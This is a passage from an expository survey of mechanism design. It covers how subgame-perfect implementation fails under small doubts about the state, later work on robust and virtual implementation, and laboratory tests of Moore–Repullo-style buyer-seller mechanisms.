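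Game theorists have proposed various restrictions on what players may infer from unexpected moves. Aghion and colleagues check one of them, Cho's *forward induction equilibrium*, and find that it allows the buyer to infer from a challenge that the seller saw "low", though "high" may seem the more natural inference. Under this criterion, if a move has another explanation, players should not attribute it to someone whom it could only have hurt. But a challenge could benefit the seller whichever signal she saw, because it would bring her 15 instead of 10 if the buyer accepted the offer.

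So the bad equilibrium is possible, which is enough to defeat full implementation, but the theory doesn't imply that it is likely. The nearly honest mixed equilibrium also exists with these signals. Experiments are needed to learn how real buyers and sellers behave under slight uncertainty, and Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2017) ran them in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*.

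The bad equilibrium also requires that the buyer's signal not be far more accurate than the seller's. If it were, as in the earlier pattern, a buyer who saw "high" would stay confident of high quality whatever he thought the seller had seen. He would buy at 6, so his threat to refuse would again not be credible.

### Any sequential mechanism for a non-monotonic rule

Theorem 3 largely rules out avoiding the problem with a cleverer mechanism. It applies to two or more players with any preferences, quasi-linear or not, and to rules that accept several outcomes in a state. It requires finitely many states and a mechanism with finitely many stages and finitely many moves at each point. Players may move simultaneously within a stage but see everything that happened before it.

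Suppose such a mechanism implements a rule in subgame-perfect equilibrium under complete information, but the rule is not Maskin monotonic. Then there is a sequence of priors approaching complete information, each with a sequential equilibrium, for which the equilibrium outcomes in some state converge to an outcome that the rule does not allow.

The proof starts from Maskin's argument. If the rule *f* is not monotonic, there are two states θ and θ′ such that *f*(θ) = *a* does not fall in anyone's ranking when the state changes from θ to θ′, but the rule requires a different outcome in θ′. The mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium *m*\* in θ that leads to *a*. *m*\* is also a Nash equilibrium in θ′, where *a* is the wrong outcome. It cannot be subgame perfect there, so it must involve an empty threat. That threat is worth carrying out in θ, so the players will also carry it out in θ′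 if an unexpected move convinces them that the state is θ.

Aghion and colleagues create this belief with a single kind of error, much as Chung and Ely had done for one-shot mechanisms. In state θ, with small probability δ, one player chosen at random wrongly receives the signal for θ′. All other signals are correct. A player who sees the signal for θ therefore knows the state. A player who sees the signal for θ′ is almost sure that the state is θ′, but it might be θ, in which case only her signal is wrong.

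Suppose everyone who receives either signal follows *m*\*, and players who saw θ are far more likely to make mistakes than players who saw θ′. A player who saw θ′ can then be in one of three situations.

1. Nobody has departed from *m*\*. If she departs, she can obtain only outcomes that she likes no better than *a* in θ. Since *a* has not fallen in her ranking, she likes them no better in θ′ either.
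2. Somebody else has departed. She concludes that this player saw θ, and therefore that the state is θ. Because *m*\* is subgame perfect in θ, she should go on following it.
3. Only she has departed. Her own mistake tells her nothing about the state, so she makes whatever move is best given her original beliefs. With finitely many moves, there is always a best one.

A player who saw θ knows the state is θ and expects the others to play *m*\*, so she plays it too. When the state is θ′, everyone sees the signal for θ′ and plays *m*\*, and the outcome is *a*. This is true for every small δ above zero.

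In the buyer-seller example, θ is low quality and θ′ is high quality. If a high-quality item always produces two "high" signals, a buyer who thinks the seller saw "low" can be certain that quality is low. Kunimoto and Tercieux worked through a similar three-stage example with this pattern of signals. Their version of the theorem holds even if players don't maximize expected utility, as long as each player likes one plan at least as much as another whenever it gives her an outcome at least as good in every case she considers possible.

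They also explain why the bad equilibrium, which exists at every positive δ but not at zero, does not contradict an earlier result. Kreps and Wilson, who introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982, had proved that if a sequence of games approaches a limit, the limit of their sequential equilibria is a sequential equilibrium of the limiting game. But Kreps and Wilson assumed that every combination of state and signals has positive probability in the limiting game, and under complete information conflicting signals have probability zero. A buyer who knows that quality is high therefore cannot explain a challenge by supposing that the seller saw "low", but he can once that signal has any chance of occurring.

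Theorem 3 does not cover mechanisms that give players an unlimited choice of integers, which Moore and Repullo had used for their wider results. Aghion and colleagues extend it to mechanisms with a countably infinite set of moves, provided that players still have a best response at every point when they are nearly sure of the state. Moore and Repullo's general mechanism meets this condition under mild assumptions, such as continuous utilities and a closed and bounded set of available outcomes. The mechanism behind Maskin and Tirole's irrelevance theorem also meets it. A designer could escape the result only by leaving players with no best response in some situations, which would be little better.

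Under the usual additional conditions, Maskin monotonicity is enough for a one-shot mechanism to implement a rule in Nash equilibrium. So if a designer insists that every equilibrium remain good under every small doubt about the state, she gains nothing by letting players take turns. This requirement is severe, but a designer who cannot tell which doubts the players have may find it hard to justify a weaker one.

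### Why older results did not settle the matter

Game theorists already knew that small doubts can restore equilibria that rely on empty threats. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, considered an analyst who is almost sure that her model of a game is right. In their perturbed games, chance first selects one of several versions of the game. The most likely version has nearly the original payoffs. The others may have completely different payoffs, but their total probability shrinks to zero. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that every pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, even one that relies on an empty threat, is the limit of strict equilibria in such perturbed games.

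In their proof, each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that her payoffs make one particular strategy best for her whatever happens. There is one crazy type for each strategy. If anybody else is crazy, a sane player's payoffs also change, so that she does best by sticking to the original equilibrium. When sane players see an unexpected move, they conclude that somebody is crazy and carry out their threats.

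These perturbations let players care directly about the moves they make. That is less reasonable in a mechanism, where many moves are announcements the designer made up. The buyer has no reason to care about announcing "low" except for what he gets and pays as a result. Even the most restricted perturbations that Fudenberg and colleagues studied let payoffs depend arbitrarily on moves. Aghion and colleagues changed only what the players know, so they had fewer perturbations to work with and needed a different proof.

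Without crazy players, a threat has to be worth carrying out in some state that could really occur. This is why the failure of monotonicity matters. The buyer gains from refusing the item at 6 only when quality is low, so his threat to refuse is credible only if he comes to believe that quality is low.

Fudenberg and colleagues also found that fewer equilibria can be justified if each player knows her own payoffs and only the other players are uncertain about them. She then learns nothing about her own payoffs from an unexpected move. But she may still conclude that the player who made it has unusual payoffs and will later act differently than she had expected, so some equilibria with empty threats survive. Eccles and Wegner (2016) later studied sequential mechanisms under a similar assumption in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*.

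### Rules that survive

Monotonic rules do much better. Aghion and colleagues call a social choice function *robustly implementable* if some mechanism meets two conditions for every sequence of priors that approaches complete information. First, some sequence of sequential equilibria has outcomes that approach the desired outcome in every state. Second, no sequence of sequential equilibria has outcomes that stay away from the desired outcome.

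A one-shot mechanism can meet the first requirement by making the desired equilibrium strict, since a positive margin protects it against small enough doubts.

The second requirement follows if the mechanism's equilibria have a *closed graph*, meaning that as priors approach complete information, the limit of any sequence of equilibria at those priors is an equilibrium under complete information. In a one-shot mechanism that implements the rule, a bad outcome is never an equilibrium under complete information, so someone can gain a definite amount by departing from the strategies that lead to it. That person still gains if beliefs change only slightly. The threat in a sequential mechanism may fail under even a small initial doubt, because an unexpected move can change beliefs completely.

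With at least three players, a slightly modified version of Chung and Ely's one-shot mechanism meets both requirements, under much the same conditions as theirs. In quasi-linear settings with unlimited transfers, every Maskin monotonic function satisfies these conditions.

Unfortunately, contract theorists are usually interested in rules that are not monotonic. The sale at 14 or 10 is one of them, although it becomes monotonic if the designer changes it very slightly. Suppose that the buyer still pays 10 or 14 according to quality, but that there is now a 1% chance that he does not get the item. Compare the deal intended for low quality with a guaranteed purchase at 10.11:

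| | Pay 10, get the item with 99% probability | Pay 10.11, get the item for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's payoff, quality low | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Buyer's payoff, quality high | 3.86 | 3.89 |

The buyer prefers the intended deal when quality is low and the guaranteed purchase when it is high. The deal therefore falls in his ranking when quality rises, so a monotonic rule can change the price. In the original sale he was already certain to get the item, so the designer could not offer him a higher chance of getting it.

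The same method works with any small probability in place of 1%. But, as with virtual implementation in general, the parties will want to renegotiate when the buyer fails to get the item. If they expect this from the start, the small chance of losing the item no longer separates the two qualities, and the method fails. The example also falls outside the theorem, which needs at least three players. For two parties who can make payments, Aghion and colleagues rely on a 1990 result by Moore and Repullo for full information.

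### A role for ownership

Maskin and Tirole had argued that rational parties could write contracts that made ownership irrelevant. Aghion and colleagues weaken that argument, because the contracts rely on the kind of mechanism that small doubts can upset. They then offer a positive reason why ownership might matter, in a setting where the parties' information differs greatly rather than slightly.

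A seller can invest to improve an item before selling it. The buyer will learn whether it is worth a high or a low amount to him, but the seller will not, and nobody else can observe her investment. If they do not trade, whoever holds the item can get the low value by using it elsewhere.

Let the two values again be 14 and 10, and suppose for illustration that making the probability of high quality equal to *i* costs the seller 4*i*². A small increase in *i* brings an expected benefit of 4 per unit and costs 8*i* per unit, so the efficient choice is *i* = 1/2. The total surplus is then 12 − 1 = 11.

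If the seller owns the item, a simple contract comes close to this. The buyer has the right to buy at 13.90, and does so if the item is worth 14 to him. Otherwise the seller keeps it and gets 10 elsewhere. High quality is therefore worth an extra 3.90 to the seller, so she chooses *i* = 3.90/8 = 0.4875, and the surplus is above 10.99. The parties can bring the surplus as close to 11 as they like by setting the price closer to 14.

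Now suppose that nobody can use the item elsewhere. An efficient contract must then have the buyer take it almost every time, since an unsold item is wasted. If he gets it with probability *q*<sub>H</sub> after reporting high quality and *q*<sub>L</sub> after reporting low quality, an honest report is in his interest only if

10(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>) ≤ *p*<sub>H</sub> − *p*<sub>L</sub> ≤ 14(*q*<sub>H</sub> − *q*<sub>L</sub>),

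where *p*<sub>H</sub> and *p*<sub>L</sub> are his payments. As both probabilities approach 1, the two payments have to become equal. The seller then earns the same whatever the quality and has no reason to invest, which leaves a surplus of 10. The contract could make her pay an outsider whenever the buyer reports low quality, but the money lost in this way would itself keep the parties from an efficient result.

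Aghion and colleagues interpret the right to use the item elsewhere as ownership, as Grossman and Hart had done. This right makes the buyer's refusal informative without wasting the item, so the price can depend on quality. But the example does not follow from their theorems about small doubts. In it, the buyer's information is completely private and only one party invests, and they compare an unsold item worth 10 with one worth nothing. They describe the example as a first step.

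## 2013 to 2024: which small doubts are fatal

Aghion and colleagues' general theorem shows only that, for each mechanism it covers, at least one pattern of small doubts is damaging. Over the next decade, economists worked out which doubts are harmful, and how much a designer gains by requiring only one good equilibrium instead of requiring all of them to be good.

### Who learns from whom

In the bad equilibrium of the sale at 14 or 10, the buyer changes his mind about the item's quality because the seller challenges him. Eccles and Wegner rule this out by studying private-value perturbations, in which each player is certain of her own preferences.

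Their main example is a firm that makes a wage offer to a worker. The numbers here are invented but fit the rankings they assume. The worker produces 80 for the firm, which can offer him 30 or 50. He could earn 20 elsewhere if he is a low type and 40 if he is a high type. If he refuses, the firm gets nothing. With full information, the firm offers 50 to a high type and 30 to a low type. This rule is not monotonic, because it switches from 50 to 30 when the worker is a low type instead of a high one, even though a wage of 50 does not fall in anyone's ranking.

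Now suppose the firm is slightly unsure of the worker's type. A low type still accepts 30 and a high type still refuses it, because neither learns anything about himself from the offer. Offering 50 earns the firm 30 for certain, while offering 30 earns it 50 if the worker accepts and nothing if he refuses. The firm therefore offers 30 when it is more than 60% sure that the worker is a low type. With any fairly accurate signal, the only equilibrium gives the right wage whenever the signal is correct.

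If the worker is unsure of his own type, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone gets 50. A worker unexpectedly offered 30 would conclude that he was a high type and refuse.

Eccles and Wegner prove that this holds generally for two players who move one after the other. If a two-stage mechanism implements a rule under full information, it also does so under every small enough private-value perturbation, whether or not the rule is monotonic. The second mover knows what she wants and has nobody left to predict, so she behaves exactly as before. The first mover has not yet seen any move that could mislead him. Let *D* be the difference between his best and worst possible payoffs, and δ the least he loses by making a wrong move when his signal is correct. He still makes the right move if the probability ε of a wrong signal satisfies

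2ε*D* < δ.

In a three-stage mechanism, the second player has to predict what the first mover will do at the third stage, and his first move may change her prediction. Eccles and Wegner show this with a version of Moore and Repullo's mechanism for the firm and the worker. The sale at 14 or 10 has the same problem. Suppose the buyer knows the quality for certain, the seller is almost sure of it, and the fine is 10 instead of 9. Then there is an equilibrium in which the buyer announces "high" whatever the quality. If the seller hears "low", she concludes that the quality is high and the buyer made a mistake, so she challenges him.

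| Buyer's payoff | Quality high | Quality low |
|---|---|---|
| Announces "high" | 0 | −4 |
| Announces "low" and faces a challenge | −2 | −5 |

Every buyer therefore pays 14, even for an item worth 10. It does not help that the buyer is certain of his own preferences, because the seller is the one who draws the wrong conclusion. (With a fine of 9, a buyer with a low-quality item would lose 4 either way, so the equilibrium would still exist, but only just.)

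A two-stage mechanism avoids this. The seller asks for either 13.90 or 9.90, and the buyer accepts or refuses. She asks for the higher price if she is more than about 71% sure that quality is high. The price is nearly right, but the buyer goes without the item when she wrongly asks for 13.90.

Small doubts do not always make a three-stage mechanism fail. In another of Eccles and Wegner's examples, the firm can challenge either of the worker's two announcements, so no equilibrium has both types always making the same one. The only equilibrium is mixed, and high types occasionally lie in it. They lie less often as the firm's signal improves, so the outcome is almost always right when the signal is accurate enough.

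Eccles and Wegner suggest that their condition separates the rules people use in practice from those they don't, since many real contracts begin with an offer that the other side accepts or refuses. They support this with examples rather than a survey of contracts. Their result also holds if the second mover is slightly unsure of her own preferences, as long as the first mover knows much less about them than she does.

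### Nearly right outcomes and small payments

A designer may still want every equilibrium to be good when players are unsure of their own preferences. One option is to accept a small probability of the wrong outcome. Kunimoto (2013), in *Robust virtual implementation with almost complete information*, proved that with at least three players, a designer who accepts this can implement any social choice function under small doubts about the state.

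The proof relies on a finite mechanism that works by repeated elimination, like Abreu and Matsushima's. In each of its finitely many rounds, the eliminated messages are worse by some positive amount, so they are still eliminated when doubts are small enough. The players must be nearly sure of the state, nearly sure that the others are nearly sure, and so on for as many levels as there are rounds. The version of the house mechanism with 1,000 reports takes 1,002 rounds, so this argument would require near-certainty at 1,002 levels.

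Jain and Lombardi (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Continuous virtual implementation*. They found that, with at least three players and a condition on preferences, any rule has a finite mechanism whose equilibrium outcomes all stay close to the desired ones when preferences are nearly common knowledge.

These results share the usual weakness of virtual implementation, which is that the designer must commit to an occasional wasteful outcome. Kunimoto also assumes that people evaluate lotteries by expected utility. An earlier theorem by Abreu and Sen, for Nash equilibrium under full information, required only that people prefer to have probability shifted from a worse outcome to a better one. Someone who overweights a 1-in-100 chance can satisfy Abreu and Sen's condition but not Kunimoto's.

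Kunimoto also needs a way to make any one player worse off without hurting the others. Fines do this, but it can't be done in a group whose members all want the same thing. With only two players, there must also be, for any two states, a lottery that one player likes no better than the desired outcome in one state and that the other player likes no better than the desired outcome in the other. Fining both players would be enough if the money can go to an outsider.

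Another option is to keep the decision exact and allow small extra payments. *Implementation with Transfers* (Kunimoto, Chen and Sun, 2016) shows that this works for any incentive compatible rule if players have private values. A rule is *incentive compatible* if honesty is a best response when everyone else is honest. This requirement only makes honesty one equilibrium of a simple reporting game, but the theorem gives a mechanism in which every equilibrium produces the rule's decision.

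Their mechanism extends the one that Abreu and Matsushima proposed for exact implementation in 1994. Abreu and Matsushima had conjectured that their approach would also work when players have incomplete information. Chen, Kunimoto and Sun give an example in which the approach fails because one player's preferences depend on what another knows, and they identify an extra condition under which it works. Players who ignore small losses remain a problem for any mechanism with small fines.

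Chen, Kunimoto and Sun then returned to continuous implementation, which requires one good equilibrium to change smoothly with beliefs. In *Continuous Implementation with Small Transfers* (2019) and *Continuous implementation with payoff knowledge* (2023), they obtained much more permissive results than Oury and Tercieux had. The later paper attributes the difference to what players know about payoffs. Oury and Tercieux's severe restriction arises when small perturbations can change that knowledge as well as players' beliefs about each other.

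### The good outcome can survive

If one good equilibrium is enough, even Moore and Repullo's mechanism does better than Aghion and colleagues' results might suggest. Takahashi and Tercieux (2020), in *Robust equilibrium outcomes in sequential games under almost common certainty of payoffs*, study the outcomes of sequential games rather than the players' plans. They call an outcome robust if every nearby game with incomplete information has an equilibrium that produces nearly the same outcome.

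They prove that every finite sequential game without special coincidences in its payoffs has at least one robust outcome. Any robust outcome is also subgame perfect. So if the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves, the outcome found by working backwards is the only robust one.

For the sale at 14 or 10, every prior close enough to complete information therefore has an equilibrium in which the buyer almost always pays the right price. The mixed equilibrium described earlier is one example. The mechanism keeps partial implementation even though honest behaviour may no longer be an equilibrium.

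Subgame perfection alone is not enough for an equilibrium to survive small doubts if players move simultaneously at some stage. In one of Takahashi and Tercieux's examples, a player can take a payoff of 2 and end the game, or continue to a second stage in which she and another player choose at the same time. There they can coordinate on 3 for her and 1 for him, or 1 for her and 3 for him. If she expects to get 1, she takes the 2. But suppose there is a tiny chance that she is someone who always continues and plays for the 3. If she normally stopped, he would take her continuing as a sign that she was that person and would settle for 1. She would then do better by continuing even if she were not that person, so the equilibrium in which she takes the 2 disappears.

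### How a rare bias spreads

Takahashi and Tercieux assume that each player almost always has one particular set of beliefs. Kajii and Morris proposed a stricter test in 1997. They called an equilibrium of a game with full information robust if every game where the players' payoffs are almost certain to be the original ones has an equilibrium close to it. The players share a common prior but may have any beliefs about each other that are consistent with it.

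Pei and Strulovici apply this idea to mechanisms, and also let players pay to learn the state. In their example, a CEO wants to sign a contract if it is legally sound and reject it if flawed. She cannot tell which, so she hires two experts, here called Ana and Ben. Suppose that reading the contract costs each of them $1,000, that neither cares what the CEO decides, and that the contract is sound with probability 40%.

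In the simplest scheme, both experts report "sound" or "flawed". If the reports agree, the CEO follows them and pays each expert the same bonus. If they disagree, she decides by coin toss and pays neither expert. With a large enough bonus, there is an equilibrium in which both experts read the contract and report honestly.

Now suppose there is a tiny probability η that Ana has a large private stake in seeing the contract rejected. Let *k* be a random number from 0, 1, 2 and so on, with probability η(1 − η)<sup>*k*</sup>, so each number is slightly less likely than the one before. Ana has this stake only if *k* is 0. She learns only which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on contains *k*. Ben learns only which of the sets {0, 1}, {2, 3} and so on contains it.

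1. If the number is 0, Ana says "flawed" without reading the contract.
2. If Ben learns that the number is 0 or 1, he thinks 0 slightly more likely. He therefore expects Ana to say "flawed" more often than not, whatever is in the contract. His best reply is to say "flawed" too, and he doesn't need to read it.
3. If Ana learns that the number is 1 or 2, she thinks 1 slightly more likely. In that case Ben will say "flawed", so she does the same.

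The argument continues through all the numbers, so in the only equilibrium nobody reads the contract and the CEO always rejects it, even if the chance of bias is one in a million.

This chain affects everyone, even though both experts are almost certain to be unbiased. The chains in Oury and Tercieux's test, by contrast, may involve only very unlikely types.

### Unequal bonuses

Pei and Strulovici's first remedy is to treat the two reports differently. The CEO signs only if both experts say "sound", and she pays more for agreement on "sound" than for agreement on "flawed". The following bonuses, in thousands of dollars for each expert, satisfy their conditions:

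| Ana ↓ / Ben → | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | reject, 2 | reject, 0 |
| **Sound** | reject, 0 | sign, 8 |

Suppose Ana thinks that Ben is honest with probability *p* and otherwise says "flawed" without reading. If she reads the contract and reports honestly, she expects

0.4 × 8*p* + 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 3.2*p* + 0.2.

If she always says "flawed", she expects

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 0.8*p*.

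Honesty is better if *p* is above 0.45. The threshold is below one half, which limits how far the bias can spread. When Ben learns that the number is 0 or 1, he gives up on honesty only if he thinks 0 has a probability of at least 55%. That requires the probability of 1 to be no more than 0.45/0.55, or about 82%, of the probability of 0. For the chain to continue, the probability of 2 must be no more than 82% of that of 1, and so on. The affected numbers therefore have a total probability of at most

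η(1 + 0.82 + 0.82² + …) ≈ 5.5η.

If the chance of bias is 1 in 1,000, a chain of this kind can spoil at most about 5.5 cases in 1,000. Pei and Strulovici use a lemma by Kajii and Morris to extend the argument to every other pattern of beliefs with a common prior.

A biased expert might instead want the CEO to sign. If Ana always said "sound" for that reason, the higher bonus would encourage Ben to copy her, and the chain would spread again. But a flawed contract is signed only if Ben also calls it sound, so if he never does, Ana gains nothing by lying about it. Reading the contract and reporting the truth earns her an extra 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average, more than the cost of 1, so even a biased Ana is honest.

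### A message for biased experts

This remedy fails if Ana wants the CEO to sign and is also unable to read the contract, or would find it very costly. She then says "sound" every time, and Ben has a reason to copy her. Pei and Strulovici solve this by adding a third message, in which an expert confesses to a bias in favour of signing. The CEO treats a confession like a report of "sound" when she makes her decision, but pays different bonuses:

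| Ana ↓ / Ben → | Flawed | Sound | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flawed** | reject, 16 | reject, 0 | reject, 15 |
| **Sound** | reject, 0 | sign, 22 | sign, 0 |
| **Confession** | reject, 15 | sign, 0 | sign, 15 |

Suppose Ana wants the contract signed but cannot read it, and Ben never calls a flawed contract sound. If she always says "sound", she earns 22 at most 40% of the time, or at most 8.8 on average. If she always confesses, she earns 15 at least 60% of the time, or at least 9 on average. The CEO's decision is the same in both cases, so she prefers to confess.

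Her confession does not make confessing common. Experts are paid more for agreeing on an honest report than for confessing, so an unbiased expert still prefers to read the contract and report honestly if the other expert does so at least half the time. So in one equilibrium, both experts are almost always honest and the CEO almost always makes the right decision.

The comparison between 8.8 and 9 works because a flawed contract is more likely than a sound one. Pei and Strulovici's general theorem likewise requires one state to be more likely than any other. With *n* states, each player has 2*n* − 1 messages, one for the most likely state and two for each of the others. Such a mechanism can implement any social choice function, monotonic or not, with only two players. If the cost of learning the state has a known limit, the designer does not need the confessions, and *n* messages are enough.

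The theorem assumes that players care about their messages only because of the decision and payments that result. If Ana simply enjoyed saying "sound", she would not switch to the confession, and the bonus of 22 could lead everyone to copy her. Like Aghion and colleagues, Pei and Strulovici exclude such tastes, which seem especially unlikely here because the experts' reports are private.

The bonuses can be expensive. Reading the contract costs the two experts only 2, but if the contract has a 40% chance of being sound, the scheme without confessions must pay them more than 7.3 in total on average, and the scheme with confessions more than 24. The second figure rises without limit as that chance approaches 50%. Pei and Strulovici do not know whether a different mechanism would be cheaper.

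They also describe a modified mechanism that tolerates occasional mistakes in reporting and slightly inaccurate readings of the contract, but not players who systematically settle for a nearly best action. In the scheme above, an expert who finds that the contract is flawed gets 16 for saying so and 15 for confessing. If both experts ignore the loss of 1 and confess, the CEO signs a flawed contract. She could widen this margin by multiplying all the bonuses, but her cost would rise in proportion.

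### Where this approach stops working

Pei and Strulovici also show that their result depends on unusual preferences being rare. If the experts' biases can be arbitrarily large and are not rare, no finite mechanism comes close to implementing a rule that varies with the state. Suppose a mechanism gets sound contracts signed even when Ana always hates signing. Ben must then have reports that she cannot block. If Ben always loved signing, he could use the same reports to get flawed contracts signed. For any finite mechanism, some perturbation produces an error at least proportional to the probability of unusual preferences. But if the designer knows a limit on both the biases and the cost of learning, even the simplest scheme works with a large enough bonus.

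Full implementation fails for a reason unrelated to bias. If Ben ignores the contract and always sends the same message, Ana's bonus depends only on what she says. She then has no reason to pay for information, and if she doesn't pay for it, Ben has no reason to either. Pei and Strulovici prove that if players do not care how the decision fits the state, or if learning costs enough, every finite mechanism has an equilibrium in which nobody learns the state. Even virtual implementation is then impossible. Abreu and Matsushima, and later Kunimoto, avoided this problem by assuming that the players know the state, or nearly know it, without paying.

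The designer can do better if one player has a suitable stake in the decision. Suppose Ana owns shares in the company, so that signing benefits her more when the contract is sound. If reading the contract takes little enough effort, the CEO can choose payments that make Ana want the right decision, and can ignore Ben. Every equilibrium is then good, and remains nearly good under small perturbations.

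Costly information also makes Oury and Tercieux's test harder to pass. Pei and Strulovici find that when players care only about money and learning has any positive cost, no finite mechanism works for a rule that varies with the state.

In all this work on rare biases, the designer starts from a model in which the players' payoffs are common knowledge. Morris and Ui (2026), in *Incomplete Information Robustness*, study starting models that already include uncertainty. In their example, two players want to choose the same action in one state and different actions in another. The states are equally likely and neither player knows which has occurred, so each expects a payoff of 1/2 whatever they do. Morris and Ui add a rare third state and a chain of information like Ana and Ben's. As the third state's probability approaches zero, the players coordinate correctly almost every time and earn 1,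 although each still thinks the two original states are about equally likely. No ordinary equilibrium of the starting model produces this outcome.

Morris and Ui therefore look for robust outcomes in a wider class, where the players' actions may be correlated but no player learns anything from her own part of the correlation. Their main condition uses a *potential*, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever she alone changes her action. If a game has a potential, the set of correlated outcomes that maximize the potential's expected value is robust. They prove a similar result for a more general kind of potential.

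These conditions are sufficient, but there is still no complete list of robust games except in special cases. Pei and Strulovici say they would probably need such a list to find the cheapest way for the CEO to pay her experts.

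## 2014 to 2021: how people play these mechanisms

Moore and Repullo's mechanism works only if a buyer who has lied takes the offer that exposes him. In the sale at 14 or 10, refusing costs him only 1 but costs the seller 24, leaving her with −9 instead of 15. The mechanism therefore withstands adversarial selection only for ε below 1.

The designer can improve on this slightly by setting the offer just above 5 and the fine a little above 9, which would raise the limit to nearly 2. Raising the fine alone only increases the harm the buyer can do to the seller. With a fine of *F*, the seller gets 6 + *F* if the buyer accepts and loses *F* if he refuses, so a refusal costs her 6 + 2*F* and still costs him 1. With a fine of 100, refusing would cost her 206 and him 1.

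Adversarial selection treats ε as a fixed amount. If people instead compare what revenge costs them with the harm it does, a large fine makes revenge more attractive, because it reduces what they give up for each dollar the seller loses from about 4 cents to half a cent.

### A test in which revenge is expensive

In 2009 Aghion and Holden, who had worked on the theorems about small doubts, tested a version of the mechanism in a laboratory at the University of Melbourne with the experimental economists Ernst Fehr and Tom Wilkening. They wanted to study beliefs and uncertainty, so they chose payoffs that made revenge expensive.

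A good is worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, with equal probability. He announces one of these values and pays half of it, unless the seller challenges him. A challenge costs him a fine of 25 and brings an offer at 25 if he announced 20, or at 75 if he announced 70. If he accepts, the seller receives the price and the fine. If he refuses, she also pays 25 and nobody gets the good. When the good is worth 70, the payoffs are as follows:

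| Course of play | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Announces 70, no challenge | 35 | 35 |
| Announces 70, challenge, refuses | −25 | −25 |
| Announces 20, no challenge | 60 | 10 |
| Announces 20, challenge, accepts | 20 | 50 |
| Announces 20, challenge, refuses | −25 | −25 |

A liar who refuses gives up 45 to take 75 from the seller, or 60 cents per dollar. Few people will pay that much.

The 348 undergraduates in the experiment kept the same role for 20 rounds and met a given partner at most once in each half. In the ten rounds where both players knew the value for certain, the last two stages went almost exactly as the theory predicts. Sellers challenged 93% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest announcements, and over 90% of the liars they challenged accepted the offer.

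Yet buyers with a good worth 70 announced 20 in 31% of cases. The rate fell slowly and settled at about 25%. In later sessions of 30 or 40 rounds, the rate was close to 40% at the end, so experience did not stop the false announcements.

These buyers were afraid that the seller would challenge the truth. Aghion and colleagues established this in the longer sessions, where 90 people took part and had a financial incentive to state their beliefs accurately. The last two columns below follow from the payoffs above:

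| | Challenges to an honest "70" | Challenges to a lie | Expected payoff from honesty | Expected payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sellers did | 9% | 85% | 29.5 | 26 |
| What buyers expected, on average | 30% | 59% | 17 | 36.5 |

Telling the truth earned buyers slightly more than lying, but most buyers, including most of those who told the truth, believed the opposite. In 73% of honest announcements of 70, the buyer's stated beliefs implied that a lie would have earned more. Much of the honesty therefore came from a dislike of lying, a motive that the payments were supposed to make unnecessary and that Kartik, Tercieux and Holden built into their mechanism.

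About a quarter of the buyers lied in every one of the last ten rounds and accounted for 64% of all lies. These buyers never saw what a seller does after an honest announcement, so they had no way to correct their beliefs.

To check that buyers had lied because they feared a challenge, Aghion and colleagues ran sessions in which a seller could not challenge an announcement of 70. In the second half of these sessions, only 7% of buyers with full information and a valuable good lied. In the sale at 14 or 10, a "high" announcement already ends the game, so the buyer need not fear being challenged for it, the most damaging fear in the experiment. Such challenges cannot be removed from the general mechanism when both players have preferences to report.

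### What imperfect signals add

In the other ten rounds, the players saw signals. The computer represented the good as a container of 20 coloured balls, all but one or two in the colour that matched the good's value. Each player saw one ball, drawn separately, so each signal was wrong 5% or 10% of the time.

| | Full information | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who saw "high" and announced 20 | 31% | 46% | 52% |
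| Sellers who saw "high" and challenged an announcement of 20 | 93% | 85% | 89% |
| Sellers who saw "low" and challenged an announcement of 20 | 5% | 21% | 19% |
| Buyers who saw "low", announced 20 and accepted the offer after a challenge | 2% | 28% | 30% |

Noise therefore raised an already high rate of lying by 15 to 21 percentage points. When sellers could not challenge an announcement of 70, 10% noise still raised the rate from 7% to 27%, so the effect does not depend on the fear of such challenges. In further sessions with signals that were wrong only 1% of the time, buyers lied about as often as with 5% noise, which supports the claim that tiny doubts matter.

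The evidence for the theory's explanation of why they matter is weaker. The honest equilibrium disappears here because a buyer who saw "low" and then faces a challenge should suspect that the seller saw "high". The good is then worth 45 to him on average, so he accepts the offer at 25, and a seller who saw "low" has a reason to challenge him. The last two rows of the table fit this reasoning. But Aghion and colleagues calculate a mixed equilibrium for selfish players in which buyers who saw "high" never lie. To explain the extra lies, they have to assume that buyers are somewhat vindictive, which makes false challenges unprofitable and leads to a different equilibrium.

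Sellers kept challenging most lies, often enough to make lying unprofitable, so the players did not settle into the bad equilibrium in which buyers always announce the low value and sellers never challenge. But buyers didn't expect sellers to challenge so often. With full information, 42% of buyers thought that a seller would always challenge a lie, and with noise only 25% did.

### A test in which revenge is cheap

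The payoffs were chosen to make revenge expensive, which many applications do not allow. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tested the mechanism on the problem Maskin and Tirole had wanted it to solve, with the kind of large fine that the general proofs rely on.

The seller first chooses her effort. Low effort costs her 30 and produces a good worth 120 to the buyer. High effort costs her 120 and produces a good worth 260, which raises the joint surplus from 90 to 140. The buyer sees the value and announces any multiple of 20 from 100 to 300. If he announces 260, the price is 190, and each 20 he takes off the announcement lowers the price by 15. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 250 and is offered the good at 5 above the value he announced. If he accepts, she receives that price plus the fine.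 If he refuses, she pays 250 too and the good is destroyed.

Without challenges, the buyer would always announce 100, and the seller would have no reason to make a high effort. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium with challenges, the seller makes a high effort, the buyer announces honestly, and each gets a payoff of 70.

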